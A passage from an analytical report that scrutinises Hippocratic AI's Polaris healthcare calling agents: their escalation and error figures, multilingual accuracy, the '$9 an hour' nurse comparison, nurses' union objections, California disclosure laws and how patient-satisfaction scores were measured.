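According to the 2026 paper, the agents escalated 3.4% of connected calls in June 2025 and 0.77% in August. Immediate transfers fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the change to better specialist models that ask more precise follow-up questions, and describe it as a reduction in needless transfers. In announcing Polaris 4, Mukherjee went further and claimed that the system escalates only when a patient needs a clinician immediately.

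Fewer needless transfers would be a benefit, since nurses who receive too many may stop taking them seriously. But a system can also transfer fewer calls because it misses more emergencies, so readers need separate rates for missed emergencies and needless transfers. Mukherjee and colleagues give only a combined escalation error rate, which fell from 0.32% for Polaris 3 to 0.07% for Polaris 4. They grade all of Polaris 4's errors as harmless.

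The figures do not fit the company's explanation well. Out of every 10,000 connected calls, the agents escalated 340 in June and 77 in August, a drop of 263. If most of those 263 were needless and reviewers counted needless transfers as errors, the earlier error rate should have been around 2.6%, not 0.32%. If reviewers do not count them, the remaining errors would mostly be calls that the agent should have escalated or handled differently, about one for every 11 that it did escalate. Such errors would also have become rarer, which would be in the company's favor.

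The mix of calls may also have changed. Overall escalations, immediate transfers and escalation errors all fell by 77% to 79%. Adding many routine calls in which hardly anyone reported a symptom would have the same effect, even if the escalation specialist had not improved. A change in the mix would not explain all the results, because laboratory errors fell by more than 90% and medication errors by only half. Escalation rates for the same type of call in both months would show how much the specialist had improved.

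The company has at least one persuasive example. A woman who rang to make an appointment was obviously distressed and described several falls, a blow to the head, severe weakness, a painful hip and Crohn's disease. The agent treated the combination as high risk and passed her to a member of staff. Telecare Aware's editor had found that the company's demonstrations lacked complicated cases like hers.

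### Languages, accents and age

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that speech recognition errors disproportionately affect people who do not speak English. A system may mistake the Spanish "sí" for the letter C and miss a patient's "yes". Arabic is harder because its dialects differ widely and training data are scarce. General-purpose Arabic systems often get more than 30% of medication names wrong. Polaris runs several recognisers and chooses each name by a vote among them. The researchers say this greatly reduces the problem, but they give no error rate with this method.

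In its March 2025 announcement of Polaris 3, Hippocratic AI claimed 99.83% accuracy in Spanish, higher than the model's overall rate of 99.38%. It reported an average of 99.09% across nine non-English languages, including Spanish. If each language counts equally, the other eight average about 99.0%, so wrong answers are roughly six times as common in them as in Spanish. The announcement includes no sample sizes and no separate figure for Arabic.

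The company's main evidence that its agents can reduce inequality is *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025). It is a retrospective study of calls that WellSpan Health made in September 2024 to 1,878 patients who were eligible for bowel-cancer screening and had no active online health profile. The agent spoke Spanish to 517 of them and English to 1,361, explained the screening and offered a home stool test. Of the Spanish speakers, 18.2% asked for a test, compared with 7.1% of the English speakers. After adjustment for demographic and call differences, the Spanish speakers' odds of asking for one were still about twice as high.

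This result is encouraging for a group with historically low screening rates. Bhimani and Baker, in *Closing the Care Gap*, cite it as evidence that AI can narrow gaps in care. But the AI called both groups, so the study cannot show whether the AI did better than a bilingual person or a letter in Spanish would have. HealthLeaders reported WellSpan's concern that language problems might cause Spanish speakers to miss the usual mailing or a doctor's advice, so more of them may have said yes because fewer had already had a proper offer. Baker would reply that WellSpan might not have had the staff to make these calls at all.

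Bhimani and colleagues acknowledge that the study was short, covered one health system and did not track who completed the test. Nine of the 12 authors worked for Hippocratic AI. Above all, the study measured how many people accepted an offer, so it does not show whether the agent gives equally accurate medical advice in both languages.

There is even less evidence on other differences between patients. Mukherjee wrote that Polaris 4 understands "diverse patient voices and accents", but neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper breaks down errors by accent, age, hearing or race. In a kidney-monitoring programme with 5,590 older adults, patients, including those aged 75 and over, completed more calls after an AI welcome call. That shows they were willing to stay on the line, but not how well the agent understood them.

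The closest thing to a test of accents is AMI, a set of recorded English meetings among mostly non-native speakers that is part of a public speech-recognition benchmark. Polaris's error rate on AMI was 12.36%, higher than the 8.98% and 10.19% of the two open models compared. Meetings are also hard to transcribe because people talk over one another, so accents may explain only part of the gap.

### Reports of harm

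The company's technical papers describe no patient injured after a call, and neither Dinsmore's essay nor the Associated Press report identifies one. The company appears to keep records that could be used to test its claim of zero harm incidents. Mukherjee and colleagues list "incident reports" and "verified safety events" among the material that staff examine in safety reviews, but they do not say how many there have been or what happened.

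## Patient trust and the comparison with nurses

Even an agent that never gave wrong advice could take work from nurses or gain more trust from patients than it deserves. The argument over both concerns began with the price of the company's agents.

### Nine dollars an hour

On 18 March 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it was working with Hippocratic AI on agents that talk with patients in real time. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants to Replace Nurses With AI for $9 an Hour* (2024) reported that a page on Hippocratic AI's website compared a nurse at $90 an hour with an agent at $9. Popular Science's *Silicon Valley wants to deploy AI nursebots to handle your care* pointed out that registered nurses in the US earned an average of $38.74 an hour in 2022. The agent's price is nearly a quarter of that official average, compared with a tenth of the company's figure. The company may have added benefits,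 overheads or agency fees to reach $90.

The $9 was also not a fixed price. By July 2024 the website advertised named agents, such as "Linda" for heart-failure patients, at an estimated "less than $9 an hour". In *Chatbots Aren't Nurses*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2024) read out the footnote, which described this as the lowest price available after testing was complete.

Gizmodo called the partnership perhaps the most dystopian of Nvidia's announcements that day. Business Insider argued that cheap avatars would do nothing about the low pay and poor conditions that make nurses leave hospitals.

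In March 2025 the Associated Press, in a report carried by Euronews, wrote that the company had dropped the $9 language and now emphasised its testing. The report gives no reason for the change because the company did not grant an interview. Shah had earlier said in a podcast interview, Fixing Healthcare's *AI vs. healthcare's staffing crisis with Hippocratic's CEO*, that the agents cost $9 an hour, and called this a game-changer for short-staffed health systems. A summary of the interview, It's Time to Transform our Health System's *Generative AI in Healthcare with Hippocratic AI*, links to a page dated 5 February 2025, so the interview came before the AP report and is not evidence that Shah kept quoting the price after the company had dropped it.

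The company still sells its agents partly on cost. In *Built For Trust*, Hippocratic AI gives no hourly rate but says customers report an average return of 12 times their spending, partly from "freed-up clinical capacity". Hippocratic AI (2026) also advertises "Lower Pricing" in the headline of its Polaris 6 Ultra announcement.

### The nurses' case

Mahon, of National Nurses United, made this argument most fully on Bender and Hanna's podcast, which is devoted to mocking AI hype. The company had publicised tests in which Polaris beat nurses at a few medication and laboratory tasks. Mahon objected that putting those results next to hourly rates "completely erases everything else that nurses do". Software can list a drug's interactions, Mahon argued, but it takes experience to know which one matters for a particular patient. Mahon added that patients often lack the right words for what is wrong,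 and a nurse can work out what they mean.

Mahon also noted that the company considered its agents unsafe for diagnosis but apparently treated nursing as "fair game". That reading has some support in the 2024 paper, where Mukherjee and colleagues describe the agents' work as "low risk non-diagnostic tasks typically performed by nurses". However, some of those tasks, such as responding to chest pain or a toxic dose, are not low risk.

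This is a strong argument against the advertising but a weaker one against the agents themselves. Mahon compared them to a drug handbook with a face, but the company trains them to ask follow-up questions and to recognise indirect signs of illness. A nurse on the phone would also miss some of what nurses notice at the bedside, such as a patient's expression or smell, so the fair comparison is with a nurse making the same call. Such calls are a small part of most nurses' work, so an hour of them at $9 cannot replace an hour of nursing.

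Mahon's claim about de-skilling is harder to judge. Hanna feared that nurses would end up labelling data for the software, and Mahon predicted that hospitals would then decide they didn't need nurses for that either. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a possible early stage of this at Mount Sinai in New York, where an agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart-stent procedure. The unit's director said it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, which is about nine hours a week, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job. Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, testified that nurses must still check its work, and it isn't clear whether the director subtracted that time. The hours saved also don't measure whether nurses are losing skills. The magazine does not name Sofiya's supplier, so this is evidence about phone agents in general.

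The union accepts that AI might help its members, but it wants hospitals to hire more nurses and federal law to set safe staffing ratios (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*). Its fear that AI will replace nurses goes beyond one company's advertising. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said at his confirmation hearing that "you cannot distinguish" one clinic's AI nurses from a human being. Striking nurses in New York last winter carried signs reading "Ask for a real nurse".

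### Would anyone else have made the call?

Hippocratic AI's main reply is that its agents make calls that would otherwise not happen. Shah told Fixing Healthcare that health systems could check on every patient at risk, instead of only the sickest 5–10%. He also said that missed blood-pressure monitoring had contributed to his mother's heart failure. The company describes a 78-year-old with no follow-up and a dangerously high blood pressure of 208/103, whom its agent passed to a nurse.

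Hippocratic AI reported that Polaris 3 calls averaged 9.5 minutes. At $9 an hour, a call of that length would cost about $1.40, compared with about $6 in wages for a nurse. At the lower price, a health system might well pay for calls it would never ask a nurse to make, in which case no nurse would lose work.

Dinsmore cites time-and-motion studies to argue that nurses spend too little time on patient education for automating it to save much. He adds that, according to the consultancy McKinsey, nurses spend more time updating records than on anything else and want more time with patients. If so, the company has automated a part of the job that nurses would like to keep.

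Nurse Co-Pilot, the company's newer product for hospital wards, is a problem for both sides. It talks to patients who are already in hospital, so the company's reply that its agents make calls nobody would otherwise make does not cover it. Fierce Healthcare's *Hippocratic AI rolls out 2 new tools aimed at expanding clinical access* quotes Shah as saying that the product gives every nurse an AI assistant. Hippocratic AI says Nurse Co-Pilot takes medication histories, educates patients and saves each nurse nearly four hours per shift. That is nearly a third of a 12-hour shift, which is hard to reconcile with Dinsmore's claim that nurses spend little time on such work.

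If the figure is right, a hospital could let its nurses spend those hours with patients, as the company intends, or cover the same work with two nurses instead of three. Hospital managers would decide which, which helps explain why the union wants staffing ratios in law.

The company's second reply is that its agents hand patients to a human nurse on any red flag. Bender and Mahon answered that a nurse should be providing the care all along. Their answer is persuasive where a nurse is available, but much less so where the patient would otherwise get no call.

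The company's third reply is that nurses helped shape the product. On 14 February 2024, Hippocratic AI (2024) announced a Nurse Advisory Council with ten initial members, led by two nurses on its own staff. The members were to advise on areas including care pathways, safety policies and patients' experience, but the announcement gave them no power to block a release. The $9 comparison drew bad press a month later, and if the council saw the comparison beforehand, its members either approved it or could not stop it.

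Nursing organisations do not all share the union's view. The American Nurses Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Nurses Association, accepted money from Hippocratic AI for three $10,000 grants to nurse-led projects. Some nursing leaders are therefore willing to work with the company, but the grants provide little evidence about the agents because none of the three projects appears to test them.

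### The word "nurse" and the duty to disclose

Bender and Mahon also discussed the title "nurse", which the law reserves for people with a licence. On its website, the company called its products "genAI healthcare agents" but pictured them in scrubs and gave them roles such as chronic kidney care. Bender thought the company was doing everything short of calling them nurses. Reporters at Gizmodo and Business Insider wrote of "AI nurses". In the November 2026 interview with NEJM AI, Shah refused to use the word "nurse".

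Hippocratic AI is based in California, where the law now gives it good reason to avoid the title "nurse". Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers and the organisations that use their products from using terms, in advertising or in the product itself, that imply a licensed human is providing the care. Because the ban concerns wording, it is less clear how it applies to a picture of someone in scrubs or a voice that sounds like a nurse's.

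Under an earlier California law, Assembly Bill 3030, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to give patients clinical information must tell them that it is AI and how to reach a human. On a voice call, they must say that it is AI at both the start and the end. The law exempts administrative matters such as scheduling and does not cover insurers or drug companies, which also buy Hippocratic AI's service.

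It is difficult to tell what the agents say about themselves on live calls. *Built For Trust* promises a "natural, empathetic conversation" but does not mention disclosure. The best clue is in *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, a study by company staff Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues. At the end of each completed call, the agent asked how likely the patient was to recommend "this AI care service". Patients who stayed that long heard that it was AI, but the study does not report how the agent introduced itself.

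Mahon worries about a frightened patient who may not see well and could mistake a realistic avatar for a person. The introduction matters most for such a patient. Patients on the phone have even fewer clues that they aren't talking to a person. Mahon added that patients would trust an agent more because their own hospital provided it.

### Warmth as a reason for trust

Dinsmore mocks the company's description of one agent, Ava, as "a beacon of warmth and understanding", and imagines a grandmother telling her family about her new friend at the clinic. In March 2024 Business Insider found that some agents came with a choice of bedside manner, such as "engaging" or "direct", and that the roles included a companion for lonely people in assisted living.

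The company engineers this warmth. NVIDIA describes a technology the two companies developed together, "Empathy Inference", meant to "forge emotional connections with patients". Much of it comes from fast responses. Popular Science reported that, in the company's internal research, people's ability to "emotionally connect" with an agent rose by 5–10% or more for every half-second cut in response time. A faster answer is no more likely to be correct, so patients may come to trust an agent for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

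The 2024 study suggests that even professionals can like a caller who gives incorrect advice. Its nurse raters found such advice in nearly one in five calls from human nurses, but said they would take another call 92% of the time.

Mukherjee and colleagues defend warmth by arguing that rapport makes patients more satisfied and ultimately improves outcomes. This is plausible, because a patient who is embarrassed about skipping tablets may admit it to a friendly caller, and the agent can't help unless the patient mentions the problem. But the same friendliness also makes wrong advice more convincing.

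Dinsmore's other objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate agent. He cites research showing that supportive follow-up calls to suicidal patients reduce later attempts, and argues that they work because the patient hears "your life matters; we care about you". He says patients take a call from a bot to mean that the staff are too busy and important to ring. His son's health plan had records showing that his son had stopped taking his antidepressants and owned guns, but nobody contacted him. Dinsmore wants AI to search the records for such patients and a person to call them.

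Whether Dinsmore is right depends on why the calls work. A machine cannot provide the benefit of knowing that another person cares, but it might provide any benefit that comes from asking about medication or getting someone to help quickly. He offers no evidence that separates these explanations. An agent's call might be better than no call for a patient nobody would otherwise phone, though a hospital with cheap automated calls may also feel less pressure to find people to make them.

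Hippocratic AI excludes mental health disorders from its agents' work, so it does not offer the service Dinsmore imagines. Patients can still mention suicidal thoughts on any call, and the company's safety page includes a recording of an agent handling such a call.

Shah came closest to conceding Dinsmore's point for the company when he said the hospice project gave families too little emotional support. His account supports Dinsmore on calls where comfort is a large part of the purpose, but it is much less relevant to a reminder to book a mammogram.

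### What the satisfaction scores measure

The company's comparison of bedside manner comes from the 2024 study, in which clinicians played the patients. The table shows the share of favourable answers.

| Question | Human nurses, rated by nurses | Polaris 1, rated by nurses | Polaris 1, rated by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the caller listen to you? | 94.52% | 89.75% | 89.62% |
| Did the caller care about you? | 89.77% | 88.15% | 86.84% |
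| Did you feel comfortable confiding? | 88.81% | 88.93% | 88.45% |
| Did the caller get to know you as a person? | 57.58% | 78.43% | 74.71% |
| Would you take another call? | 92.25% | 88.97% | 88.89% |

Mukherjee and colleagues average the first four questions into a score for bedside manner. Among nurse raters, Polaris scores 86.32% and the human nurses score 82.67%. Without the fourth question, the human nurses would be ahead by about 91% to 89%.

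That question is also odd to ask someone playing a part, because the "person" the caller got to know was partly invented. The result may still reflect a real difference, since Polaris may have asked more about the patient's life while the human nurses kept to their objectives. But the researchers left out participants whose first calls were short, which may have removed some of the people who liked the AI least.

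In March 2025 Hippocratic AI reported figures that come closer to real patients' views. It said that patient satisfaction had risen from 8.72 out of 10 with Polaris 2 to 8.95 with Polaris 3, and that patients' comfort in confiding had risen from 88.93% with Polaris 1 to 94.60%. The 88.93% is identical to the score that nurses playing patients gave in 2024, so it did not come from real patients. If the 94.60% did, the company compared two different groups, and if it came from clinicians again, it does not measure patients' comfort.

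The 8.95 average may also leave out many of the patients who disliked the calls. Sanz Ausin and colleagues studied 4,415 calls to and from patients with chronic conditions, whose average age was 72. The agent itself asked for the rating, and only at the end of completed calls, so the researchers had ratings for 1,919 calls, or 43%. Some of the other patients were probably busy, and some may have suspected a scam or disliked talking to a machine. If the 8.95 came from a similar share of calls and the missing patients would have given an average of 6, the true average would be about 7.3. Patients may also be reluctant to give the agent a low score directly, although some might find it easier to be frank with a machine.

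The company also cites longer calls as a sign of engagement. The average call rose from 5.5 to 9.5 minutes with Polaris 3's new features. One feature is a memory that carries details such as a patient's worries, family and hobbies from one call to the next. This partly addresses Bender's objection that a patient who rang back the next day would find "no relationship there". In the study, each remembered detail that the agent used was associated with 2.47 more minutes of call time, but only 0.54 more among completed calls. Longer calls also give an agent more chances to mention what it remembers, so the memories may not have caused the extra time.

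The agents' use of memories had no significant link with satisfaction. Sanz Ausin and colleagues caution that the study may have been too small to detect one, since agents used memories in only about 250 calls. Patients averaged 1.05 calls each, so almost none could learn over repeated calls whether the agent deserved their trust.
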